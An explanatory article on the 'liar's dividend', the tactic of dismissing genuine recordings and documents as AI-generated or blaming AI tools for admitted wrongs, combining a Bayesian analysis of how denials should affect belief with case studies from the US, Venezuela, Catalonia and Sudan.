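# Blaming AI for true allegations: how generative AI affects the credibility of corporate and political denials

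## What it means to blame AI for a true allegation

People who face damaging evidence can now blame it on generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images, sound and video on request. In September 2025, President Donald Trump said that AI had probably produced a video of a bag falling from a White House window, after the White House press office had already explained the footage as maintenance work. Such claims are sometimes true, because people do forge recordings with AI and AI programs do make errors. False claims may be easier to believe because people know that such forgeries and errors occur.

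### Two forms of the excuse

The accused can blame AI for a true allegation in two ways. They can say that the recording, message or document is an AI forgery, or they can admit the wrong but blame it on a chatbot or other AI system.

Suppose a company's customers receive a letter with false claims about a product's safety. A spokesperson could call the evidence AI-made, saying that the company never sent the letter and that somebody faked it. The spokesperson could instead blame an AI tool, saying that the company did send the letter but that a drafting program put the claims in and no employee meant to mislead anyone.

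In a less common variant, the accused dismisses a chatbot's true statement about them as an error. A chatbot might correctly tell a user that a regulator once fined a company, and the company might reply that the chatbot was hallucinating, meaning that it presented something false as fact. The reply isn't absurd, because chatbots do hallucinate. But it is weak against anyone who looks further, because they can find the regulator's decision and confirm the fine without relying on the chatbot.

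The two forms rely on two separate kinds of unreliability. AI can produce convincing forgeries, and it can make mistakes that nobody intended, such as hallucinations. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that it appears to record something that did not happen. Deepfakes have done real damage. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025), a survey of laws against false information online, describes robocalls in January 2024 that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home, and a company worker in Hong Kong who paid out £20 million after a deepfake video call.

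These weaknesses supply different innocent explanations. If somebody forged the letter, the company did nothing and is the victim of a fraud. If a drafting program wrote it, the company still bears much of the responsibility, because the letter went out under its name and somebody chose the program and let it write without a check. An examiner can often test a claim of forgery from the file and its history, but testing a claim about a tool requires the tool's logs, which are usually held by the organization making the excuse.

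### The liar's dividend

Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, which they posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the California Law Review in 2019. The term refers to the benefit a liar gains by calling true, damaging evidence fake when people know that fakes exist.

Most of the harms described in *Deep Fakes* begin with a forgery that convinces people of something that never happened. In the case discussed here, the liar's dividend arises when a person calls a genuine, damaging recording of themselves a deepfake. The public has learned from news stories and official warnings that AI can make convincing fakes. Listeners cannot easily tell which recordings to doubt, so they doubt this one too. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". They expected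 it to be helped by existing distrust of news organizations, which politicians were already exploiting with the phrase "fake news". They also expected it to be helped by motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting whatever suits one's prior beliefs, because a supporter who would rather not believe a recording now has a respectable reason to reject it.

This prediction could fail. It assumes that education makes people warier of everything, and only such indiscriminate wariness helps a liar. Education might instead make people better at judging which recordings to doubt, for instance by teaching them to ask where a clip first appeared.

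The article's opening example also points to a limit on false denials. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that González seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Fact-checkers could expose the fake quickly because the genuine image was already circulating widely and available at its source. It would be just as hard to disown a real recording when anyone can look up the original. Still, the worry about education has lasted. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) recommended more teaching of media and AI literacy but conceded that raising awareness can itself add to uncertainty and distrust.

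### Phony tapes and fake photos before generative AI

People were calling genuine evidence fake before generative AI. In January 2017, leaked recordings featured a voice like that of Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, insulting women and Black people. An earlier recording had contained insults to disabled people. Fouts called the new ones "phony, engineered tapes", as Schiff, Schiff and Bueno recount in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), and blamed political enemies. One of them, county executive Mark Hackel, denied any involvement in the latest recordings, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Warren Mayor Fouts denies racist recordings alleged to be him*.

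Mike Duggan, the mayor of nearby Detroit, proposed a test that an innocent man would want to take. In remarks quoted in CBS News' *Jim Fouts, mayor of Warren, Michigan, denies making racist, sexist comments*, Duggan said that if someone had framed Fouts, that person had committed felonies, and Fouts should go to the State Police that same day and offer voice samples to prove the fakery.

WDIV Local 4, a Detroit television station, had the first tape examined anyway. It obtained the complete original, a seven-minute discussion of having to attend a Special Olympics event, and took it to Primeau Forensics. Ed Primeau spent hours on the recording and its metadata, the technical details stored with the original file, and concluded that nobody had altered or synthesized it. The later tapes came from a different source. Voice analysis matched those tapes to Fouts, but there was no metadata to check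 because the source had not handed over the originals at that point.

The evidence against Fouts's denial was strong for the first tape but weaker for the tapes about women and minorities, which the phrase "phony, engineered" referred to. Schiff and colleagues write of "expert confirmation" without making this distinction. Fouts also called another recording, obtained by Deadline Detroit, both phony and out of context. This did not help his denial, because words can be taken out of context only if somebody really said them.

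Fouts won a fourth term in November 2019 while still insisting that political enemies had manufactured the tapes (Michigan Public, 2019). His win does not show that the denial helped him, because voters had other reasons to keep or remove a long-serving mayor, and nobody can say how he would have done if he had apologized or said nothing.

The Spanish precedent is less clear. On October 1, 2017, police used force to stop an independence referendum in Catalonia that Spain's constitutional court had ruled unconstitutional. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, told Sky News, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012." HuffPost UK's *Spanish Foreign Minister Alfonso Dastis Points To 'Fake Photos'* also reports that Sky's reporter in Barcelona, Mark White, who had watched police pull people out of polling stations, answered that it is hard to fake things that happen in front of you.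 Three weeks later, Dastis told the BBC that "many" of the pictures had turned out to be fake.

DFRLab's *Fake Photos in Catalonia?* (2017) traced one supposed video of the police crackdown in Catalonia to a general strike in 2012, and confirmed that someone had pasted a giant Catalan flag into a real photograph from the day of the vote. But it also found that many of the dramatic images were authentic, including one of a woman with a bleeding forehead, whose son wrote that she was injured as she tried to vote. Human Rights Watch (2017) separately interviewed victims and witnesses, reviewed footage and medical evidence, and found that police had at times used excessive force in all three places it investigated.

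Dastis, when pressed, said that not all the pictures were fake, and DFRLab judged that the claim was not false. But a true remark about some pictures cast doubt on the others. Schiff and colleagues class the episode with false claims of misinformation, but it seems better described as a half-truth. The fakes that DFRLab described were old footage with a wrong caption and photos altered by ordinary editing, not deepfakes.

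Generative AI reduces what people must believe to accept such a denial, because an enemy with a grudge can now make a fake without a skilled engineer. In 2017, Fouts's story required both. A year later, as *Deep Fakes* describes, a New York Times reporter still needed almost 3,000 photographs to put his own face, semi-realistically, on an actor's body. In August 2026, Veltman reported for NPR in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* that fakes of late-night television hosts were spreading online and were easier to create than other deepfakes.

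Some public figures appear to blame AI for true allegations. Mbofana (2026) writes in *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?* that prominent people in Zimbabwe whose voices turn up on leaked recordings blame voice cloning "almost without exception". This is a columnist's impression, not a count, and some of those people may be telling the truth.

### Telling a false denial from a true one

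Two facts matter about any such episode: whether the evidence is real, and whether the accused denies it. Together they give four situations.

| | The accused calls it fake | The accused does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence is real** | False denial. Any gain from it is the liar's dividend. | Admission, apology or silence |
| **The evidence is forged** | True denial | The forgery goes unanswered |

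The two situations in the left-hand column look the same to outsiders. On December 3, 2026, a 23-second audio clip surfaced on VeniceIntel, a social media page about local crime. In it, a voice like that of Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass made harmful remarks about immigrants (MyNewsLA, *Bass Blasts \`AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online*, 2026). The next day Bass responded, "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated" (Newsroom America, *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake*, 2026).

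A politician targeted by a forgery would say exactly this, but so might one who had really been recorded. We therefore cannot tell from the statement alone which row of the table the Bass clip belongs in. The explanation is plausible in Los Angeles, where the campaign of Nithya Raman, a candidate for mayor, had filed ethics complaints in October against a super PAC, a political spending group, over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her, as Seedorff reported in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (2026).

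Authentication means establishing that a recording or document is genuine, unaltered and correctly attributed. All three conditions matter. The 2012 strike video from Catalonia was genuine footage, and it failed authentication only because people attributed it to the wrong day.

Finding where an item first appeared is often the most dependable way to check whether it is real. When a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticizing Karen Bass and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, came under suspicion in September 2026, fact-checkers traced it to a podcast from the summer of 2025. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) adds that six AI-detection tools found no sign of AI generation in the footage. The podcast is the better evidence, given that Schiff and colleagues describe such detectors as unreliable.

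Some recordings are never authenticated. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister, Shamsul Iskander, and a Brazilian governor, João Doria; in both cases people have disputed whether the footage was real. We cannot properly count such cases as either true or false denials. We can identify a denial as false only when the evidence was good enough to authenticate, and those denials are probably the ones that fared worst. A lie that worked because nobody could find the original file would remain among the unresolved cases. Collections of known examples may therefore understate how well the tactic works, though we cannot tell from them by how much.

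Even when a recording is shown to be authentic, the person who denied it may not have lied, since people forget what they said and may sincerely believe that a recording is fake. Proving that a recording was forged also does not prove the accused innocent, because someone can forge evidence of something that really happened.

### What AI adds to a denial

People denied true allegations long before they could blame AI, often with some success. A fair measure of what blaming AI adds has to exclude the effect of denial alone. The natural comparison is therefore a plain denial, in which the accused says "this is not true" without mentioning AI, deepfakes or misinformation.

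Denials that bring up misinformation tend to follow one of two strategies, which Schiff and colleagues named and later tested in survey experiments. In the first, informational uncertainty, the accused stresses how hard it is to know what is true today. Schiff and colleagues give the example of Dastis, who appealed for patience because fake photos were circulating. In the second, oppositional rallying, the accused says opponents made up the story and asks supporters to unite against them, as Fouts did when he accused opponents of trying to "hijack" a Martin Luther King Day ceremony with phony tapes. Both strategies can be used with or without a claim that AI made the evidence.

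Invented numbers show why the comparison matters. Suppose 30% of voters would still support a politician who stayed silent about a damaging recording, 38% would after a plain denial, and 39% would after the politician called the recording a deepfake. Set against silence, the deepfake claim gains nine points, which looks like a large liar's dividend. But eight of those points come from denying the story at all:

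gain over silence = (plain denial − silence) + (deepfake claim − plain denial) = 8 + 1

Only the last point is due to AI. With other numbers, AI's effect could be large, or it could be negative if listeners found talk of deepfakes more suspicious than a simple denial.

An organization that blames an AI tool has admitted the wrong, so its response is best compared with an admission of the same wrong that blames an employee, a contractor or nobody. Comparing with a plain denial is useful when the organization denies the allegation, because it shows whether mentioning AI adds anything to saying "this is not true".

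## What a denial should do to belief, in theory

A denial should make a listener somewhat less sure that a damaging recording is genuine, because people framed with a forgery nearly always protest, while some guilty people apologize, admit it or keep quiet. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how new evidence should change a belief, gives the size of that change. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

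### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If 80 recordings in every 100 are genuine and 20 are forged, the odds that any one of them is genuine are 80 to 20, or 4. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one: 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here, the likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if the recording is genuine, divided by its probability if the recording is forged. A ratio above 1 should make the listener more confident that the recording is genuine, a ratio below 1 should make them less confident, and a ratio of 1 should leave their confidence unchanged.

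Suppose accused people call a forged item fake 95% of the time and a genuine one fake 50% of the time. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. Its effect depends on the base rate of fakes, which is the share of damaging items of a given kind that are forged. If 1% are forged, a denial lowers the odds that an item is genuine from 99 to about 52, and belief that it is genuine from 99% to about 98%. If 20% are forged, the odds fall from 4 to about 2.1, and belief from 80% to about 68%.

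Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 damaging recordings are forged and 800 are genuine. The accused call 190 of the forged recordings and 400 of the genuine ones fake. Of the 590 recordings they deny, 400, or 68%, are genuine, so about two in three denials are false even when a fifth of the recordings are forged.

In the other 410 cases the accused does not call the recording fake, and 400 of those recordings are genuine, so belief should rise to 98%. A denial can lower belief only because the absence of one raises it, which is why an accused person finds it hard to stay silent.

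The same arithmetic shows how a claim about AI can affect belief differently from a plain denial. Suppose that people framed with a forgery say "this is AI-made" 80% of the time and "this is not true" 15% of the time, while guilty people use the first reply 20% of the time and the second 30%. If a fifth of recordings are forged, the AI claim cuts belief in the recording from 80% to 50%. The plain denial raises it to 89%, because a framed person would usually have said the recording was AI-made. On these numbers, mentioning AI helps a liar a great deal, but only as long as most liars don't do it.

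### When every guilty person denies

Guilty people can learn which reply works. The more of them call genuine evidence fake, the less a denial tells the listener.

| Share of guilty people who call the item fake | Belief after a denial, 1% forged | Belief after a denial, 20% forged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 68% |
| 75% | 99% | 76% |
| 95%, the same as innocent people | 99% | 80% |

In the bottom row the likelihood ratio is 1, which means the denial is equally likely whether the allegation is true or false. It therefore carries no information, and belief stays at the base rate.

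A denial is still useful to the person making it, though. Listeners are 80% sure the allegation is true after a guilty politician denies it, but would be certain if the politician admitted it. If only 1% of such recordings were forged, the same listeners would be 99% sure. The lasting damage is this 19-point difference, which comes from the base rate of fakes and reduces belief in every genuine recording, including those nobody ever disputed.

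The philosopher Don Fallis similarly argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to their viewers. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, replied that what makes a fake believable is complicated and need not depend on its technical quality. The base rate is also defined for a particular kind of evidence, and an anonymous 20-second audio clip is a different kind from an hour of video from a public meeting. Many forged clips therefore need not make anyone doubt the video of the meeting.

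A base rate of 20% is probably high for most kinds of political evidence, though nobody seems to have measured the share of forgeries among damaging recordings, which is the figure Bayes' rule needs. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, found that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political deepfakes online, even during elections. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) describes highly realistic fabrications as relatively rare, although they drew more engagement than most other political categories. But both studies measure how common each type of deepfake is among deepfakes, and the Canadian study also counted images that accuse nobody, such as a picture with an altered logo.

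The base rate also depends on what forgers expect to gain. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political insiders saw realistic deepfakes of people as costly relative to their chance of success. If that changes, forgeries could become common even if the technology doesn't improve. *Political Scandal*, a formal model by Dziuda and Howell, produces a similar result for scandals in general. In the model, two parties weigh the benefits of working with a suspect politician against the damage to their reputations, and their choices produce both real and fake scandals. As the parties polarize, scandals become more likely and voters learn less from each one.

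### What further evidence can restore

Further evidence can restore a listener's belief after it has dropped to 68%. Suppose a colleague of the accused independently remembers the conversation, and such a memory is ten times as likely if the recording is genuine as if it is forged. The odds then rise from 2.1 to 21, and belief returns to about 95%.

A good deepfake detector can do as much. Suppose a detector has a 5% false-positive rate, so it passes 95% of genuine recordings. If it catches 90% of fakes, it passes the other 10%. A genuine recording is then 9.5 times as likely to pass as a fake, and belief in a recording that passes returns to about 95%. If the detector catches only 70% of fakes, a genuine recording is about 3.2 times as likely to pass, and belief reaches about 87%.

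Detectors could also become useless. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) ask what would happen if forgeries became indistinguishable from authentic media in every respect. In our example, a detector would then pass forged and genuine recordings equally often, and belief would stay at 68% however many times anyone ran it. The colleague's memory would still shift the odds by a factor of ten, because its value doesn't depend on the file. Diamantis and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from legal history. Courts have long dealt with easily falsified evidence, such as oral testimony, by letting opponents test each item against its context.

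The ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A colleague who remembers the meeting adds much more than one who only recognized the voice on the recording, since a good clone would have fooled the second colleague too. Two detectors trained on the same fakes may share blind spots, so one should not simply multiply their ratios. Scots criminal law has a rule with a similar logic. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes in a discussion of disputed media that Scots law requires evidence from a second independent source for the crucial facts of a case.

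When a company blames an AI tool, the same method applies, but the competing explanations are now that an employee meant to mislead or that the tool made an error. The base rate is how often misleading letters of that sort come from tool errors, which depends on the tool's reliability and not on the quality of deepfakes. If honest companies normally produce the tool's logs and this one won't, the refusal should count against it.

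### Signed and unsigned recordings

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an October 2026 book preprint, model what such records would do to belief. They consider a voter who sees a political recording that has no provenance record and has passed a detector. The probability that it is genuine is

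(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

where π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a provenance record, f is the detector's false-positive rate and s is the share of fakes it catches. The top line counts genuine recordings that have no record and pass the detector. The bottom line adds the fakes that pass.

If there are no provenance records and a detector catches 70% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real recordings, belief that an unflagged recording is real should be 97% when 10% of recordings are synthetic and 88% when 30% are. A detector that catches 90% of fakes raises the second figure to 96%. These figures are higher than those in the earlier example partly because the formula leaves out the denial. When 20% of recordings are synthetic, the formula gives 97% with the better detector and 93% with the weaker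 one. Including the denial from the earlier example lowers these to 95% and 87%.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the remaining doubt, which is one minus the formula's result, the liar's dividend. It seems better to call it the room for a liar's dividend. The doubt exists before anybody has lied, and the formula gives the right belief after a denial only if guilty and innocent people deny equally often.

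As provenance records spread, a recording without one becomes less believable, even if it passes a detector. If 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic and none of the 700 genuine ones carries a record, the better detector passes 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes, which gives the 96% above. If 90% of the genuine recordings instead carry a record that no forger can imitate, a liar gains nothing by calling those 630 fake. But only 70 genuine recordings are left without a record, and about 67 of them pass the detector alongside the same 30 fakes. Belief in a recording that passes without a record therefore falls to 69%, or to 42% with the weaker detector.

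Darapaneni and colleagues treat this fall as "a price on not signing", which looks reasonable for a campaign that wants people to believe its own videos, but less so for accountability. The people who make damaging recordings are often whistleblowers or bystanders, and a record of the device, the time and the signer could identify them. They have good reason to remove that record, but their recordings would then be grouped with the fakes.

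The size of this effect depends on why records are missing. If genuine recordings often lose their records by accident, a missing record is weak evidence of a fake. For example, if 90% of genuine recordings start with a record but half of those lose it before reaching the viewer, 45% still carry one, and belief in an unsigned recording that passes the better detector is 92% instead of 69%. The safety of signed recordings is also an assumption, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA, the main technical standard for such records, was not designed to determine authenticity.

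### When a false denial pays

The examples so far took the behavior of guilty people as given. Whether they deny should depend on what they stand to gain. Let B be the gain from a lie that nobody exposes and C the loss from a lie that somebody does expose, both measured against admitting the fact at the start. If p is the chance of exposure, the lie is worth (1 − p) × B − p × C on average. That is more than zero when

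p < B ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a company's manager was recorded telling staff to hide a safety fault. Compared with an admission, a lie would save the company £6 million if it went unexposed and cost it £18 million if it were exposed. Lying pays on average if the chance of exposure is below 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The company would gain an average of £1.2 million by lying if the chance were 20%, but lose an average of £3.6 million if it were 40%.

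Better and more common deepfakes make a false claim of forgery more believable, which raises B, and can make it harder to prove that a recording is genuine, which lowers p. According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Goldstein and Lohn examine how a would-be liar might estimate such gains and conclude that there is no single remedy. A company that blames its own AI tool also has some control over p if it alone holds the logs.

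Some of the gain comes even if nobody believes the lie. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, says that claiming evidence is synthetic can cause delay, lead to expensive disputes between experts and reduce the evidence's weight. Suppose the delay alone is worth £4 million to the company even if the truth comes out later, and that the £6 million already includes it. The net loss from exposure then falls from £18 million to £14 million, and lying pays if the chance of exposure is below 30%. For a politician close to an election, exposure may matter only if it comes before the vote.

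An experiment suggests that people lie much less when the reward depends on being believed. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) let students at the University of California San Diego choose between recording a video about a real news event and one about an invented event. When the false video paid double only if a viewer believed it, 33% of students lied, compared with 81% when it paid double regardless.

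Part of the reason may be that people overestimate how often the truth is believed. In a separate experiment, senders expected viewers to believe 67% of true videos and 51% of false ones, but viewers believed 56% and 52%. So people considering a false denial may underestimate B and lie less often than the condition above implies they should, at least where they need someone to believe them. But students inventing a news story face no lawsuit or lost election, so the experiment provides little evidence about how C affects the choice.

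Lying should also become less rewarding as it becomes more common. In the earlier example with 20% forgeries, a denial leaves 32% doubt when half of guilty people deny, but only 20% when nearly all do. If the company's gain shrinks in proportion, it falls from £6 million to about £3.7 million, and the highest chance of exposure at which lying pays drops from 25% to about 17%. Some guilty people should then stop denying, which would make denials slightly more believable again. In theory, the rate of false denials should therefore settle at an intermediate level rather than keep rising.

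Economists seem to have modeled related problems more than the liar's dividend itself. Belguise studies politicians who use "red herrings", or tales meant to distract from scandals. More media attention makes the tactic more tempting, which makes voters more suspicious of it. Eventually voters may become suspicious enough to vote out anyone who tells such a tale. Good politicians then stop using the tactic, only bad ones would still use it, and it fails completely.

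That outcome seems less likely for denials. A good politician can easily stop telling distracting tales, but one who has been framed can hardly stop saying so. There will therefore always be true denials for false ones to imitate. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies this kind of imitation. In its model, the audience is unsure both of the facts and of whether the speaker is honest, and a dishonest speaker sends the messages that an honest one would send if the facts were different. Even after endless messages, people who reason correctly can still disagree about what is true.

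### Where real audiences may differ

Real listeners may not know the base rate and have only an impression of how common fakes are, which could be far too high. Someone who thinks that half of all such recordings are forged should, by Bayes' rule, put the chance that a recording is real at 34% after a denial. If only 1% are actually forged, the right answer is 98%. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, separates actual deepfakes from "perceived" ones because people can reject unwelcome true information by assuming that it might be a deepfake. A liar benefits from the perceived rate, which could rise while the real one stays flat. Listeners are also unlikely to know how often guilty people deny allegations.

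A supporter of the accused might give the recording one chance in 1,000 of being genuine. An independent witness whose account multiplies the odds by ten raises that to about 1%, and a second such witness raises it to about 9%. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (Brody, 2021) proves more generally that someone who puts an exceptionally high weight on a false alternative will hardly change their mind, even while following Bayes' rule and seeing evidence against it. Evidence strong enough to persuade a neutral voter may therefore have almost no effect on a loyal one, and stubbornness alone doesn't show that people are reasoning badly.

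Many people may not update in this way. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that voters mostly do not, and suggest that the harm would then come from giving people permission to disbelieve genuine material.

Experiments are needed to show how audiences respond to denials, but their results are hard to interpret because the theory often predicts a very small effect. If people think that only 1% of damaging videos are forged, a denial should lower belief in the video by about one percentage point, which most survey experiments could not detect. A finding that false deepfake claims about video do not work could therefore mean that listeners ignore such claims, or that they weigh them correctly and still think forgeries are rare. In the second case, the claims would start to work as forgeries became more common. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) consider it premature to conclude that such claims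 about video do not work.

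## Cases in which real recordings and documents were called AI-made

When someone outside court says that damaging evidence is AI-made, reporters and fact-checkers test the claim with whatever they can get, such as a witness, an earlier copy of the file, an expert's opinion or a detector's score. Some of these checks are much more reliable than others. Later accounts sometimes overstate the evidence that a recording was real, and in some cases the accused never mentioned AI.

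### Evidence that was almost certainly genuine

The White House video that Trump blamed on AI appeared on Instagram on September 1, 2025. *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) describes a person in white pants stepping onto a second-floor windowsill and tossing down what looks like a black plastic bag. A White House official told TIME magazine that this "was a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". A few hours later, Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated, because the windows are armored and don't open.

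Trump's reason had some basis, since Michelle Obama had complained in 2015 that the windows in the White House didn't open (Newsday, 2025). But Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the shadows in the video, including the bag's, were physically consistent and that the waving flags showed none of the usual signs of AI. He also found no digital watermark of the kind that some AI programs add. The official's statement is probably better evidence than Farid's findings, because a good enough fake could pass all of his checks, whereas White House staff could find out who had been at the window.

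The denial achieved little. Reporters wrote about the contradiction, and the White House did not answer a question about it. Trump also had little reason to deny the video, since it showed no wrongdoing by him, and he may not have known what his staff had said. The episode matters mostly because he said in the same exchange, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." The remark shows that he knew the excuse was available, but it does not prove that he knowingly misused it about the bag.

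Trump had nominated Paul Ingrassia to lead the Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog agency. In October 2025, the week of his confirmation hearing, Politico published group chat messages in which Ingrassia appeared to say that the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday belonged in the "seventh circle of hell" and to admit to "a Nazi streak" (Fortune, 2025).

Ingrassia's lawyer, Edward Andrew Paltzik, sent Politico two replies, both quoted in Deseret News (2025). In the first, he suggested that the texts might not be authentic, but that if they were, they were obviously satire. In the second, he said that "in this age of AI" it is extremely difficult to authenticate leaked messages, which could be false, doctored or missing their context. Paltzik did not concede that the "purported" messages were real, according to The Star's *Watch those texts!* (2025), but he did not say that AI had made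 them either. His response is an almost pure example of informational uncertainty, and nobody could prove it false.

Blaming AI is also a strange way to deny text messages. Anyone with ordinary editing software could fake a screenshot of a chat long before generative AI, so AI adds much less to a denial of texts than to a denial of audio. Other people in a group chat can also confirm what was said. Politico confirmed the exchange with two of the six participants, ArcaMax reports. Their accounts don't depend on the file, so better forgery tools don't weaken them. Both could have been lying, but then a forger would have needed two accomplices in the chat.

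Several Republican senators said they would not support Ingrassia, who withdrew on the Tuesday evening, a day after the story appeared. The lawyer's argument may be particularly weak with senators, because they could oppose Ingrassia to avoid defending the texts, without being certain that the texts were real.

The third case began on September 2, 2025, when Trump posted a video of a US military strike on a boat in the Caribbean. He said the strike had killed 11 members of a gang controlled by Venezuela's president. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, called the video AI-generated and said this was "proven". His proof, described in Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI*, seems to have been an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini, which rated the video "highly likely" to be AI-generated, citing a cartoonish explosion and stylized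 water. Grok, the chatbot on X, gave one user a similar answer.

Neither chatbot is a dependable detector. Reuters ran the video through a manipulation-detection tool and found no sign of tampering, but said its checks were continuing, according to a report reproduced by Airwars. Much stronger evidence came three months later, on December 4, when members of Congress watched the unedited recording in closed briefings with the military commanders. The Intercept's *Video of U.S. Military Killing Boat Strike Survivors Is Horrifying, Lawmakers Reveal* (2025) quotes Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying afterward that the recording showed the US military "attacking shipwrecked sailors".

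By the week after the strike, the Venezuelan government had in practice dropped Ñáñez's claim that the video of it was AI-made. Its interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said on state television that week that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and that families were looking for missing relatives, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. Cabello was accusing the United States of murder, and the best public evidence was the video that Ñáñez had called fake, so anyone who believed Ñáñez had less reason to believe Cabello. A government that calls evidence AI-made within hours may not yet know whether it will later want people to believe that evidence.

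Somebody had edited the clip to show only the first strike, a problem that the argument about AI also did not address. The Intercept was first to report the second strike, on survivors clinging to the wreckage, which was not in the version that Trump posted. A perfect deepfake detector would have correctly identified the clip as real, and viewers would still not have seen the part that lawmakers found most disturbing.

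### A leaked recording in Sudan

In mid-2023, someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol talking with other politicians. According to African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan*, Ardol appeared to mock the army's leader and to be willing to take any offer from the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Ardol and one of the other politicians said in a joint statement on X that opponents had made the recording with AI, using samples of their voices available online. Ardol added that it was now easy to imitate even the dead.

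*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* treats the recording as proven authentic, citing the African Arguments article and unnamed "public investigations". The article describes no test of the recording, but it does offer good circumstantial evidence. It reported in October 2024 that cloned voices in Sudanese dialects still sounded robotic, even to inexperienced listeners. A forger in 2023 would have had to clone several such voices and make them interrupt each other, share inside jokes and use local slang. The recording is therefore very probably genuine, although this inference rests on what the tools of the time could do and does not rule out a skillful edit of real speech.

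To examine how people responded to Ardol's claim, the study sorted 105 of the most-liked comments under his post by whether they accepted it. Ninety-six (91.4%) expressed distrust, three (2.9%) expressed uncertainty and two (1.9%) expressed belief. The other four fit none of these categories.

The study also labeled the reasons that the distrustful commenters gave, with up to three labels per comment. About 35% of the labels were for disbelief that AI could have made the recording. One commenter pointed to overlapping voices and to a GPS device audible in the background. Another 23% were for demands that Ardol answer for his words, and 16% were for distrust of Ardol himself. A few people thought he was too unimportant to be worth faking. One wrote that they would have believed a person with status or influence, "but you're nothing". This is sound reasoning about base rates, since forgers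 mostly have reason to target prominent people.

The comments do not show that nine in ten Sudanese people disbelieved the claim, because they came from people who chose to reply to a politician on X. Such people are probably more political and more outspoken than those who read the post without replying. Ranking comments by likes also favors opinions that are already popular with the crowd, and supporters who believed Ardol may not have commented. On the other hand, the study left out comments containing profanity, which were probably hostile, so it may have understated disbelief among commenters. Nobody asked the commenters whether the recording was real, so the study had to infer their view from remarks such as that Ardol's character has been obvious for years.

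The study also analyzes a forgery, which gives another reason for caution. In March 2024, the broadcaster Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the leader of Sudan's army, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, found that it was AI-generated.

| | Ardol's post (probably genuine recording, called AI-made) | Gould's post (AI-made recording, presented as real) |
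|---|---|---|
| Comments analyzed | 105 | 106 |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Labels for AI or fakery, as a share of all reasons for distrust | 35.2% | 10.3% |

Commenters were right to reject both posts, but their reasons were often poor. Under Gould's post, the largest group of labels, 37%, was for distrust of Gould. Another 16% were for comments that seemed to accept the forged audio and argued about what it meant, for instance by defending the orders as militarily sensible. Only about a tenth were for comments on fakery. Many people reached the right conclusion because they distrusted Gould. If commenters rejected Ardol's post for the same reason, a better-liked politician could make the same false claim much more successfully.

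In another Sudanese case, supporters of the army said early in the war that Hemedti, the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had produced every recording of him since. Independent analysis found with high confidence that the recordings were authentic. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after his supposed death. Of these, 52.6% believed the video was real, and 47.4% disbelieved it or weren't sure.

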